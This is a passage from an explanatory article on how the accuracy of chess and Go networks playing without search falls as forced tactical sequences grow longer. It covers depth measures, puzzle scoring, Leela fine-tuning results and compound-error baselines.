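# How the accuracy of chess and Go networks without search changes with the depth of forced tactical sequences

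## What is a chess or Go network without search, and how is tactical depth measured?

Programs that play chess and Go with neural networks usually have two parts. The network estimates which moves in a position are good and who will win. A tree search then uses those estimates to explore many continuations before the program chooses a move. DeepMind established this design in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and its best-known open-source descendants are Leela Chess Zero (Leela) in chess and KataGo in Go.

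The program can also play without tree search, choosing each move directly from the network's estimates. A network used this way is called a raw network. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network that reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. This is surprising because many moves in chess and Go are good only because of what happens later. A queen sacrifice that forces mate three moves later would be a blunder without the mate, and a raw network has to choose it without playing out the moves that justify it.

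Learned look-ahead is any use of information about future moves inside the network itself. One way to measure it is to collect problems that require longer and longer forced sequences and plot how often the network without search chooses correctly at each length, which gives a fall-off curve. Interpreting the curve requires knowing how the network chose its move, how sequence length was measured, and what counted as a correct answer.

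### What the network outputs and what search adds

A forward pass is one run of the network on one position, and it always takes the same amount of computation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a Leela network with 15 layers. Every position goes through all 15, whether it contains a mate in one or a mate in ten.

The network produces two outputs at the end of the pass. The policy head gives a probability to each legal move, and the value head estimates the result of the game. In the Leela networks described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), the value head gives separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) added some extra outputs to KataGo, mainly to speed up training. One predicts which player will own each point of the board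 at the end of the game. Another, which the program never uses in play, predicts the opponent's next move.

The usual search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of positions one at a time. Each step is a visit; other authors write "simulation" or "playout". A visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at each point taking the move $c$ with the highest score. In KataGo the score is

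$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions explored so far below the move, $P(c)$ is the move's probability from the policy head, and $N(c)$ is the move's visit count. When the walk leaves the tree, the program adds the new position, runs the network on it once, and averages the new value into the positions above. After a set number of visits, it normally plays the move with the most visits. The policy head therefore has more influence on the early visits, and the values have more influence as visits accumulate.

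*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) includes a position in which Leela's policy and value heads favor different moves. Computers have solved this late endgame exactly, so we know that moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The policy head wrongly ranks the drawing move higher, giving it 0.1065 against 0.0974 for the winning move. The value head ranks them correctly. On a scale where 1 is a win and 0 a draw, it rates the position after the winning move at 0.3477 and the position after the drawing move at 0.0067. With ten visits so far and one to each of the two moves, KataGo's formula combines these numbers into scores of about 0.52 for the winning move and 0.19 for the drawing move. In Leela's own search, the winning move took the lead after a few visits.

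A network playing without search lacks this correction. In queen-against-rook endgames, Haque and colleagues counted 4,011 mistakes by Leela's raw policy over about 1.58 million positions, and 46 with 400 visits per move. They label the raw policy "0 simulations", while Wu describes the same way of playing as a single playout. Columns headed 0 and 1 in different tables can therefore refer to the same player.

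Most of these networks learned to imitate the results of search. Wu trained KataGo's policy head to reproduce how Monte Carlo tree search had distributed its visits across moves, and Monroe and colleagues did the same with Leela's self-play games. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on evaluations from Stockfish 16, a conventional chess engine that uses search.

### Two ways to play without search

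The simplest raw player takes the move to which the policy head gives the highest probability. This costs one forward pass.

The other way to choose a move uses the value head. The program generates every position that a legal move can lead to, runs the network once on each, and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the worst value. This takes one forward pass per legal move. Ruoss and colleagues put the average chess position at roughly 30 legal moves, and Monroe and colleagues assume 20, which they call conservative. An empty Go board has 361. Ruoss and colleagues' main networks instead take the position and a candidate move together as input and return a value for that move, which also takes one pass per legal move.

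Papers call both the policy method and the value method "searchless", but the value method looks one ply ahead. Ordinary program code makes each legal move on the board, and the network then evaluates the resulting position. A checkmate three plies away is therefore only two plies away from the position the network evaluates. With the same Leela network, Monroe and colleagues measured 93.5% accuracy on 10,000 puzzles for the policy method and 97.2% for the value method, which used twenty times as much computation. Results for the two methods should be plotted on separate curves of accuracy against depth, and the difference between them should not be credited entirely to what the network has learned.

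The policy method can also be the better one. In another of Haque and colleagues' endgame positions, moving the king to b5 wins and moving it to d6 draws. The policy head scores the winning move slightly higher (0.0728 against 0.0702), while the value head scores the drawing move slightly higher (0.2834 against 0.2707).

### Plies, moves and forced mates

A ply is one move by one player. Chess players usually number moves in pairs, one by White and one by Black, and they count only the winner's moves when naming a forced mate. In a mate in N, the side to move can force checkmate with its Nth move. That takes 2N − 1 plies, since the opponent replies after every move except the last.

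One short forced sequence appears in the sample that Lichess, a free chess website, publishes with its puzzle database. White has a queen on f7 and a bishop on a2, and Black's king has just moved to d7.

1. White plays the bishop to e6, giving check.
2. Black plays the king to d8, the only legal move.
3. White plays the queen to f8, checkmate.

This is a mate in two, and it takes three plies.

Some papers use "move" for what chess players call a ply. Jenner and colleagues do this, as they note in a footnote, so their "3rd move" is the solver's second, and their puzzles of "at least three moves" include mates in two. Haque and colleagues also count the distance to mate in plies. A reader who misses the convention will think a result is nearly twice as deep as it is.

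### Forced sequences in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. There is no checkmate, and the player who occupies or surrounds more points at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board.

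A ladder is the simplest forced sequence in Go. The attacker reduces a group to one liberty, threatening to capture it on the next move. The defender extends the group by one stone and gains a second liberty. The attacker removes one of the two, and the sequence repeats in a diagonal zigzag across the board. If it reaches the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. If it first runs into one of the defender's stones in the right place, the group escapes and the attacker is left with a string of weak stones. A ladder can last for dozens of plies, but each side has hardly any choice along the way, so the outcome depends on what lies at the end of the ladder's path.

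Life-and-death problems branch more. The solver must determine whether the side to move can save a group or kill it. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. It usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The first move is often at an unobvious point inside the group's territory, and the solver has to consider several replies to it and several answers to each reply.

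### How Lichess makes its puzzles

The four chess studies whose puzzle tests matter most here, including those by Ruoss and colleagues and by Jenner and colleagues, all drew on the Lichess collection, so the way Lichess built it affects nearly every chess curve. Lichess went through 600 million analysed games from its own site and re-analysed the interesting positions with Stockfish, which searched 40 million positions for each one. This took more than 100 years of processor time. The July 2026 file holds 6,057,356 puzzles.

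In a Lichess puzzle, the solver has only one good move at every turn, and any other move would make their position considerably worse. The one exception is mate in one, where any checkmate solves the puzzle. The opponent's replies come from the recorded line. Each entry in the file starts with the position before the opponent's last move, so the first move listed is the opponent's and the solution begins with the second.

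Most Lichess puzzles are short because they come from ordinary games. Of those counted on Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* page, about half take two moves by the solver and only 8% take four or more. The collection also excludes any combination that Stockfish could not confirm within its fixed budget of 40 million positions. Accuracy on the longest sequences is therefore measured on relatively few puzzles, all of which a conventional engine can solve.

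### Measures of depth

Solution length, the number of moves the solver must make in the recorded solution, is the easiest measure to obtain because it comes with the file. It reflects how long the solver has to keep finding the right move, but it is a weaker measure of how far ahead the solver must calculate at the start. Under the single-good-move rule, a recorded line cannot continue past a point where two moves win equally well, so a deep idea can have a short recorded solution if the win becomes easy early on. Puzzles of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. The mate in two above is rated 1760, while another two-move puzzle in the same sample, a discovered attack, is rated 998.

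Mate distance, the N in "mate in N", is better defined, because the mate takes exactly N moves against the best defence. It applies only to positions with a forced mate, and it ignores how many defences the attacker must refute. A mate in five in which every move is a check with one legal reply contains a single nine-ply line, while a mate in three that begins with a quiet move may require the attacker to refute thirty defences. The natural counterpart for ladders in Go is the length of the chase in plies, which also ignores breadth. Collections of life-and-death problems are usually graded by the strength of player they suit, which is closer to a difficulty rating than to a depth.

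Required search depth is meant to measure directly how much calculation a puzzle needs. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ran Stockfish 19 on 10,000 Lichess puzzles at search depths from 1 to 30, and labelled each puzzle with the shallowest depth at which the engine's best move was the answer. This identifies short puzzles that need deep calculation, as well as long puzzles whose first move is obvious. Surprisingly, Stockfish found the answer at depth 1 for 7,748 of the puzzles, and only 462 needed depth 6 or more.

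Even at depth 1, Stockfish can look more than one move ahead, because it follows captures until the position is quiet. It then scores the result with a neural network that learned from deeper searches. Razlighi and colleagues compared this setting with a crude rule that plays a checkmate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check. The rule found only 42.3% of the depth-1 answers.

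For deep tactics, the required search depth can also differ from the length of the sequence in plies. *Chess AI* (2021) describes how Stockfish 14 solved Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed problem with a forced mate 30 plies deep. The engine reached a nominal depth of 37 before it found the mate, because it searches moves that look unpromising to less than the nominal depth. Required search depth therefore ranks puzzles for one version of one engine, and an engine can also find the right move early for the wrong reason. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025) uses a related measure that can count searched positions or time instead of depth. This avoids the problem with nominal depth but still depends on the engine.

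Decision depth is exact because it comes from endgame tablebases rather than an engine's evaluation, but it can be computed only for solved positions. The tablebases list the outcome of every position with up to seven pieces, and the number of plies to mate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser delays as long as possible. Haque and colleagues define decision depth in a winning position as the distance to mate. In a drawn position where some moves lose, it is the longest distance to mate after a losing move.

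Decision depth is an imperfect measure of difficulty because a position far from mate can still be easy to play. Haque and colleagues count any move that keeps the result as correct, so a player 40 plies from mate may have a dozen winning moves to choose from, while someone solving a Lichess puzzle has only one. Error rates at a given decision depth and at a given solution length therefore describe different tasks, even when the number of plies is the same.

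Human puzzle rating measures how hard a puzzle is for people, not how deep it is, though researchers often use it as a stand-in for depth. Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* explains that the site treats every attempt as a rated game between the person and the puzzle. A puzzle that defeats strong players gains points, and the ratings of new puzzles fluctuate until enough people have tried them. The rating reflects everything that makes a position hard for people, so it cannot separate depth from other sources of difficulty. These include breadth and moves that look wrong, which the other measures mostly leave out. Deeper puzzles do tend to have higher ratings. The 462 puzzles for which Stockfish needed depth 6 or more had a mean rating of 2232, against 1649 for the others.

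### First move or whole puzzle

Two measures of accuracy are common. First-move accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the network's first move matches the solution's. Whole-puzzle accuracy is the share in which all of the network's moves are correct. Ruoss and colleagues report whole-puzzle accuracy, which they call "puzzle accuracy", and Lichess uses the same standard to decide whether a person has solved a puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela, scores only the first move in its search experiments.

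First-move accuracy scores only the first move of each puzzle, when the whole combination still lies ahead. It can overstate the network's ability, since a player who gives check on instinct will sometimes be right without seeing what follows. Whole-puzzle accuracy reduces the effect of a lucky first move. But longer puzzles require more correct moves, which lowers the score even if no single decision is harder, and the measure also includes later decisions, which are shallower than the first.

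Razlighi and colleagues trained an image generator to mark the next move on a picture of the board. In its most accurate single-answer setting, it found the first move in 62.5% of puzzles and every move in 38.3%. For later moves, they always set up the position after the recorded reply, regardless of the model's earlier moves, so an early error did not change the positions that followed.

They also checked whether the answer key was too strict by having Stockfish look for other moves about as good as the recorded one. Stockfish found such moves in 0.2% of first positions and 0.7% of later ones. Accepting them raised the whole-puzzle score by half a percentage point, to 38.8%, which is small compared with the 24-point difference between the two ways of scoring.

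## How much accuracy is lost as chess puzzles get harder and mates get longer?

The best raw networks now make few mistakes on a broad sample of Lichess puzzles. Monroe and colleagues measured 93.5% accuracy for the policy method and 97.2% for the value method on a set of 10,000 puzzles that several papers share, and they describe performance on it as approaching saturation. An older Leela network with about as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 82.1% and 92.5%.

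A network can have an average this high and still fail often on deep puzzles, because deep puzzles are rare. A network that failed half of the 8% of Lichess puzzles that take four or more moves, and solved all the others, would still score 96%. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested a released Leela network whose published dimensions match those of Monroe and colleagues' network. It solved 93.9% of 100,000 randomly chosen puzzles, but only 60.0% of 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher.

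Small differences between high scores also depend on who runs the test. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues scored 95.4% on the shared 10,000 puzzles in their own paper. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports 93.5% for the same network, and Monroe and colleagues report 94.2%. None of the papers explains the discrepancy, so a gap of one or two percentage points between networks from different papers is little evidence that one is more accurate.

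### Accuracy by puzzle rating

Ruoss and colleagues assembled the 10,000 puzzles, rated from 399 to 2867, to test how well a network could reproduce a searching engine's judgments. They trained the networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations of about 15 billion position-move pairs from 10 million Lichess games, each evaluated for 50 milliseconds. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorized positions cannot account for the scores.

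Larger networks solved more puzzles, with diminishing returns. The score was 88.9% with 9 million parameters, 94.5% with 136 million and 95.4% with 270 million. When Ruoss and colleagues grouped the puzzles by rating, Stockfish was the most accurate in every group, and the largest network nearly matched AlphaZero with search.

AlphaZero and Leela were tested with and without search on the same puzzles. The Leela network was T82, which *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also studies.

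| Network | Policy method | Value method | Search with 400 visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela (T82) | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

With 400 visits, Leela's failure rate on the puzzles fell from 11.4% to 0.4%, so on most of the puzzles it had failed, the policy head must have given the right moves enough probability for the search to find them.

Another experiment by Ruoss and colleagues suggests that the gap between the first two columns may come partly from training, as well as from the extra ply that the value method looks ahead. They trained three small networks on the same games and tested them on 1,000 puzzles. The network that predicted the value of each move scored 83.3%, the one that predicted the value of each position scored 77.5%, and the one that predicted only Stockfish's best move scored 65.7%. They attribute the last result mainly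 to the training data, since a best move alone leaves out how good the position and the alternatives were. Leela's policy head should be less affected because it learns from a whole distribution of visits.

Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, reasoning that a deeper network might carry out more steps of something like a search. Accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Beyond 8 layers, accuracy changed little. These scores cover all 1,000 puzzles together, so they don't show whether the extra layers helped most on the long ones.

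Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues converted every such report to a 100% chance of winning in the training data, so the networks were not trained to prefer short mates to long ones. In a game against a person, the 9-million-parameter network played a knight check on d6 that forced mate in five, although a knight check on h6 would have forced mate in three. Both moves win, but a test that compares moves with a recorded solution can count the slower mate as an error.

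The largest network still makes mistakes that lose games against strong opponents. Its blitz rating was 2895 against people but 2299 against other programs. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder.

In response, Leela's developers ran 1,000 tests on puzzles rated 2200 to 2800 for Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), requiring every move to be correct. Their newest network, BT4, solved more puzzles with the policy method than Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had solved with the value method. They found that the value method was generally about 150 rating points stronger than the policy method.

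The comparison is rough because the developers took the rival scores from a chart, so the two sides may not have faced the same puzzles, and because they used a special "optimistic" version of BT4's policy head. Monroe and colleagues later found almost no difference between a Leela network's policy method and Ruoss and colleagues' largest network over the full range of ratings (93.5% against 94.2%). If the developers' result is right, the networks differ on the hardest puzzles even though their overall averages are close.

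Two networks, T2 and T80, have the same architecture, but T80 was considerably more accurate than T2 on the hardest puzzles. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the results of its own games. Accuracy on hard puzzles therefore depends on training as well as on the size and shape of the network.

### Mates in one to mates in five

Miłosz and colleagues tested the released Leela network on forced mates of known length, which gives more direct evidence about depth than puzzle ratings can.

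For mates in one to four, Miłosz and colleagues used 20,000 Lichess positions of each length from a collection that Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. The Lichess label for mates in five also covers longer mates, so they kept only the 4,465 puzzles in which the mate takes exactly five moves. They gave the network the real moves that led to each position, because its input includes the previous seven positions. The network solved a puzzle only if the policy head's top move preserved the mate at every turn. When several moves were winning, any of them counted as correct.

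Lin and colleagues had already tested the same network on their own collection, with 5,000 positions for mates in five.

| Test | Mate in one | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miłosz and colleagues | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |

In Miłosz and colleagues' results, each additional move lowers accuracy by more than the one before, with no sudden collapse at a particular length. The successive losses are about 1, 6, 15 and 19 percentage points. The statistical uncertainty is small, at most 1.5 points either way for mates in five. The network still solves more than half of these, although the winning line is nine plies long.

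Lin and colleagues' results closely match the others on mates in four, but their accuracy then falls by only 7 points on mates in five, so the decline slows where the other results show it getting steeper. Chance cannot explain a gap of almost 13 points between samples of this size. The difference may come from how the puzzles were selected, but Lin and colleagues' set was easier even though it can include longer mates, which we would expect to make it harder. Different scoring rules could also contribute. For now, the steep loss up to mates in four is better established than the size of the drop from four to five.

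Like Leela, the image generator built by Razlighi and colleagues lost accuracy. Its first-move accuracy fell from 90.4% on mate-in-one puzzles to 69.6% on mate-in-three puzzles.

A few failures are unrelated to depth. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The policy head assigns this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it assigns to a pawn capture on g7. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%.

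### The probability of the full solution

Accuracy depends only on which move the network ranks first. A network that gives the winning move 49% and a losing move 51% fails the puzzle, just like one that gives the winning move 0%. Miłosz and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability the policy head assigns to the whole solution.

Suppose the solver has to make $M$ moves, and let $q_t$ be the total probability that the policy head gives to winning moves at the solver's $t$-th turn. The solution probability of the puzzle is the product

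$$p = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_M$$

This is the chance of playing the entire solution if the network picks each move at random according to its own probabilities, with the opponent following the recorded line. For a set of $n$ puzzles, Miłosz and colleagues report the geometric mean,

$$\bar{p} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

A geometric mean is very sensitive to values near zero. In the paper's example, three puzzles have solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.899 and 0.001. The ordinary average is 0.600, but the geometric mean is 0.093. A network that assigns almost no probability to a few solutions therefore gets a low score, even if it assigns the others a probability near 1.

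For the released network, the geometric mean probability falls from 0.915 on mates in one to 0.161 on mates in five. These numbers are lower than the accuracies because the network's first choice can have a probability well below 100%.

### What fine-tuning did at each mate length

Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further to see whether it could play better without search. They suspected that its original training, in which it learned to imitate a search, was not the best preparation for playing without one.

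The network played 1,024 games against itself at a time, choosing each move with one forward pass. Training made a move more likely if the value head scored the resulting position higher than the previous one, and less likely if the score was lower. The policy head could therefore learn from the value head's evaluation one ply later. Training ran for 2,000 updates and covered about two million positions.

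Training of this kind tends to be self-reinforcing. As moves that look good become more likely, the network tries the others less often, and it may stop trying a good move before training has shown that it is good. Miłosz and colleagues compared four ways of dealing with this.

- **No regularizer.** Nothing restrains the process.
- **Entropy bonus.** The network gets a reward for spreading probability over all legal moves, good or bad.
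- **Reverse-KL anchor.** The network pays a penalty for favoring moves that the original network considered unlikely.
- **Forward-KL prior.** The network pays a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It depends on which distribution comes first. If $b(a)$ is the original network's probability for move $a$ and $f(a)$ is the fine-tuned network's, the two penalties are

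$$\text{reverse: } \sum_a f(a)\log\frac{f(a)}{b(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{forward: } \sum_a b(a)\log\frac{b(a)}{f(a)}$$

Suppose the original network gives each of two moves a probability of 50%, and the fine-tuned network gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. The reverse penalty is about 0.69 and can hardly grow further, even if the second move's probability falls to zero. The forward penalty is already 2.76 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The fine-tuned network can therefore put nearly all its probability on one of the moves the original network favored under the reverse penalty, but must keep some on each of them under the forward penalty.

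The table gives the solution probabilities after fine-tuning, and its last column gives accuracy on mates in four. In all four runs, the network chose its moves less randomly during training once the result of a game was clear.

| Network | Mate in one | Two | Three | Four | Five | Accuracy, mate in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.915 | 0.819 | 0.615 | 0.344 | 0.161 | 77.2% |
| No regularizer | 0.993 | 0.896 | 0.492 | 0.107 | 0.011 | 79.2% |
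| Entropy bonus | 0.399 | 0.187 | 0.102 | 0.037 | 0.011 | 81.6% |
| Reverse-KL anchor | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.721 | 0.370 | 0.126 | 81.3% |
| Forward-KL prior | 0.954 | 0.894 | 0.712 | 0.411 | 0.169 | 81.4% |

All four versions solved more mates in four than the original did, and three of them solved between 81% and 82%, up from the original's 77%. The short mates had almost no room for improvement, so the gains came on mates in three and longer.

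The solution probabilities differ much more. Without a regularizer, the network became more certain of short mates but gave the solutions to long ones much less probability. On mates in five, its solution probability fell to 7% of the original network's. On mates in four, it fell by more than two thirds, even though accuracy rose by two points. The network had become nearly certain of its first choice everywhere, which left almost no probability for the correct move when that choice was wrong. From the starting position, it also put 99.9% of its probability on a single four-ply line, whereas the original network spread 95% over about 22,000 lines.

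The entropy bonus also gave 0.011 on mates in five, but for the opposite reason. It usually left the best move ranked first but moved much of the probability to the other legal moves. On mates in one, accuracy stayed at 99.95% although the solution probability dropped to 0.399, and these losses in probability multiply over the several moves of a longer mate.

The reverse-KL anchor improved on the original network up to mates in four but fell below it on mates in five. Only the forward-KL prior beat the original at every mate length, though the difference on mates in five was small (0.169 against 0.161).

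The probability a network assigns to the solution and its accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions as mates get longer. Accuracy counts only whether the network's first choice is correct, so two networks whose accuracy falls at nearly the same rate can assign very different probabilities to the solutions they miss.

### Most failures are near misses

When the original network chose the wrong move, the right one was usually its second choice. Miłosz and colleagues examined all 231,739 positions in the 100,000-puzzle set where the solver had to move. The network chose wrongly in 6,840 of them, and in 71% of those the solution ranked second. This share is for puzzles in general and may differ for long mates. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* connects some misses of this kind to late layers that demote a winning move found earlier in the forward pass.

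Fine-tuning was most likely to correct an error when the original network had ranked the solution second. The version with the forward-KL prior solved 1,405 puzzles that the original had failed, and failed 383 that the original had solved. With either KL penalty, the network corrected 29% of the errors in which the solution had ranked second and 11% of those in which it had ranked third. It corrected none of the 186 errors in which the solution had ranked sixth or lower, and none of the 390 in which the original had given the solution a probability below 5%.

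In one of the repaired puzzles, a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. The original policy head ranked the sacrifice third, but the value method would have found it, because the original value head rated the resulting position as a certain win and the alternatives at 62% or less. Miłosz and colleagues show six repaired positions, and in five of them the value head distinguished the winning move from the one the network played even before the repair. They picked these six as illustrations, so the proportion may not hold generally, but the pattern fits the value method's higher scores on the shared 10,000 puzzles.

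### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions, for the same 2,000 steps, after removing every test puzzle. Its accuracy on the 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, and on puzzles rated 2400 or more it rose from 60.0% to 68.0%. The copy had the same architecture and still used one forward pass per move, so the original network's loss of accuracy on hard puzzles is partly a result of its training and does not show the limit of what 15 layers can compute.

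The same network became a much weaker player, losing 258 rating points. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to training on a fixed collection of positions instead of positions from the network's own games. Part of the problem may be that every puzzle contains a winning tactic or a single saving move, while most positions in a game contain neither, so training only on puzzles does little to teach a network when a sacrifice fails.

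The networks trained by self-play avoided this collapse, but their puzzle scores were also a poor guide to their strength. Of these, the version with the entropy bonus had the highest accuracy on the 100,000 puzzles, 94.9%, but its rating was about the same as the original's. A forward-KL version with slightly lower puzzle accuracy had the largest rating gain, 17 points. Miłosz and colleagues ran each version only once, so versions with similar results could change order in a repeat. One version with a much stronger entropy bonus still solved 83% of the shared 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original network, and that contrast is harder to attribute to variation between runs.

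## Does the loss come from depth or from having to get more moves right?

The solver has to find one correct move in a mate in one and four in a mate in four. Whole-puzzle accuracy would therefore fall with length even if every move were equally easy to find. Only a loss larger than the extra moves alone would cause is evidence that depth itself makes puzzles harder.

### The loss that extra moves alone would cause

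Suppose a network finds each of the solver's moves with probability $p$, however deep the position, and that success on one move has no bearing on success on the next. It then solves a puzzle of $n$ solver moves with probability

$$P(n) = p^n$$

The image generator that Razlighi and colleagues trained to play chess finds the first move in 62.5% of puzzles. With $p = 0.625$, the formula gives a whole-puzzle accuracy of 62.5% for one-move puzzles, 39.1% for two moves, 24.4% for three and 15.3% for four. That is a drop of three quarters, even though the formula assumes the fourth move is no harder to find than the first. First-move accuracy would stay at 62.5% at every puzzle length, so comparing the two measures is a simple way to separate the effect of depth from the effect of having to get more moves right.

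Extra moves reduce a very accurate network's success rate much less. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents and shows that, with a 99% success rate per step, the chance of getting every step right stays above one half for 68 steps. A chess network that found the correct move 99.9% of the time at every distance from mate would solve 99.5% of mates in five, so the number of moves explains almost none of the drop to 58.0% that Miłosz and colleagues measured for Leela. The number of moves matters much more for weaker networks and harder puzzles.

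### When difficulty persists through a puzzle

The formula assumes that all puzzles are equally hard, but a network that is likely to miss the first move of a puzzle is often likely to miss the second, because both moves involve the same pieces and the same idea. Suppose the network finds each move with probability 90% in half of the puzzles and 35% in the other half. The average is still 62.5%, but whole-puzzle accuracy falls more slowly than the formula predicts as the number of moves grows.

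| Solver's moves | Every puzzle at 62.5% per move | Half at 90%, half at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Two | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Three | 24.4% | 38.6% |
| Four | 15.3% | 33.6% |

For two-move puzzles, the difference between the columns equals the variance of $p$ across puzzles:

$$E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here the variance is $0.275^2$, or about 7.6 percentage points. In the extreme case, the network finds every move in 62.5% of the puzzles and none in the rest, so the curve is flat. If finding the first move somehow made finding the second less likely, accuracy on two-move puzzles could be as low as 25%.

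Whole-puzzle accuracy above $p^n$ is therefore a sign of persistent difficulty, provided that the scoring requires every step. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a similar baseline, in which doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single segments of a software task, which predicts about 35% for chains of 20, but it completed 72.7% of those chains. Part of that surplus comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. This doesn't affect Lichess puzzles, where one wrong move fails the puzzle.

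### Image generators that choose chess moves

Razlighi and colleagues report both first-move and whole-puzzle accuracy by puzzle length, although they did not use ordinary chess networks. They used the image editor Qwen-Image-2.1 and the video generator Wan2.2, both diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise in steps. They fine-tuned each model on three million Lichess puzzles and tested it on 10,000 others from different games.

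Each model receives a picture of the board. The image model tints the starting square of its move blue and the destination red. The video model plays out up to eight plies, including the opponent's replies, and shows the board after each one. Neither model receives the rules of chess or uses search, and an illegal move counts as an error. The test puzzles span eight rating bands, from below 1000 to above 2500, so the results are not comparable with Leela's 93.5% on an easier set.

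The image model normally removes the noise in 20 steps and the video model in 30. When Razlighi and colleagues stopped both after one step, first-move accuracy rose from 56.0% to 62.5% for the image model and from 56.4% to 63.9% for the video model.

Their explanation is that the first step produces an average of all the candidate pictures. If $I_m$ is the picture with move $m$ marked on it and $\pi_m$ is the probability that the model gives to the move, the output after one step is

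$$\hat{x} = \sum_m \pi_m I_m$$

The strongest marks then usually show the most likely move, while the full procedure picks one move at random, in proportion to the probabilities. If three moves have accurate probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the one-step choice is right 50% of the time and a random draw 38%. Reading the output after one step is therefore similar to playing the top move of a policy head, and it also takes a single run of the network. The results below use the one-step output unless stated otherwise.

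The models did more than copy moves from similar training positions. Copying the move from the most similar position gave the right answer 18.6% of the time, and a majority vote among the 16 most similar gave it 27.0% of the time. In another test, Razlighi and colleagues removed a piece or moved it by one square. The image model kept its choice on 94.7% of boards where Stockfish's best move stayed the same. Where the best move changed, the model kept its choice on 35.9% of boards and found the new best move on 43.6%.

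### First-move and whole-puzzle accuracy by length

The table groups the puzzles by the number of moves the solver must make. The first-move figure for two-move puzzles is estimated from the overall average and the other groups.

| Solver's moves | Video, first move | Video, whole puzzle | Image, whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| Two | about 65% | 49.4% | 47.0% |
| Three | 57.4% | 25.8% | 23.6% |
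| Four or more | 57.1% | 12.3% | 11.4% |

The video model's whole-puzzle accuracy halves from three-move puzzles to those with four or more moves, while its first-move accuracy hardly changes. Having to get more moves right can account for this drop. One more move at 57% accuracy would reduce whole-puzzle accuracy from 25.8% to about 15%, and the last group also includes puzzles of five or more moves.

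The drop from one move to two is different, because first-move accuracy also falls by about 27 points. But the type of puzzle changes along with the length. At least 853 of the 859 one-move puzzles in the test are mates in one. In the whole collection, by Lichess's published counts, forced mates make up about 94% of one-move puzzles, 24% of two-move, 12% of three-move and 7% of longer ones. A network that is good at finding checkmates will therefore seem to get worse with length, even if it looks equally far ahead in every puzzle.

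Overall, the image model solved 38.3% of the puzzles. Razlighi and colleagues calculated that it would have solved 33.1% if its success on each move were independent of its success on the others. They conclude that difficulty tends to persist across a puzzle. One error could not have caused the next, because they always set up the recorded position before asking the model for another move.

The 5-point surplus overstates the evidence for persistence within a puzzle. Applying the average accuracy per move to puzzles of every length roughly reproduces the 33.1%. By that calculation, the image model should have solved 62.5% of the one-move puzzles, but it solved 90.2%, which accounts for more than two points of the surplus. These puzzles have no second move for difficulty to carry over to, so this part of the surplus shows only that some lengths are easier than others.

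Later moves in a puzzle also test the effect of depth, because less of the combination remains to be calculated. In puzzles longer than one move, the image model found about 60% of first moves and 62.8% of later moves, while the video model found about 61% and 66.0%. Later moves were thus somewhat easier, even though neither model was trained to make predictions from those positions. Including the easy one-move puzzles raises the image model's first-move accuracy to 62.5%, almost the same as its accuracy on later moves.

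### Accuracy by required search depth
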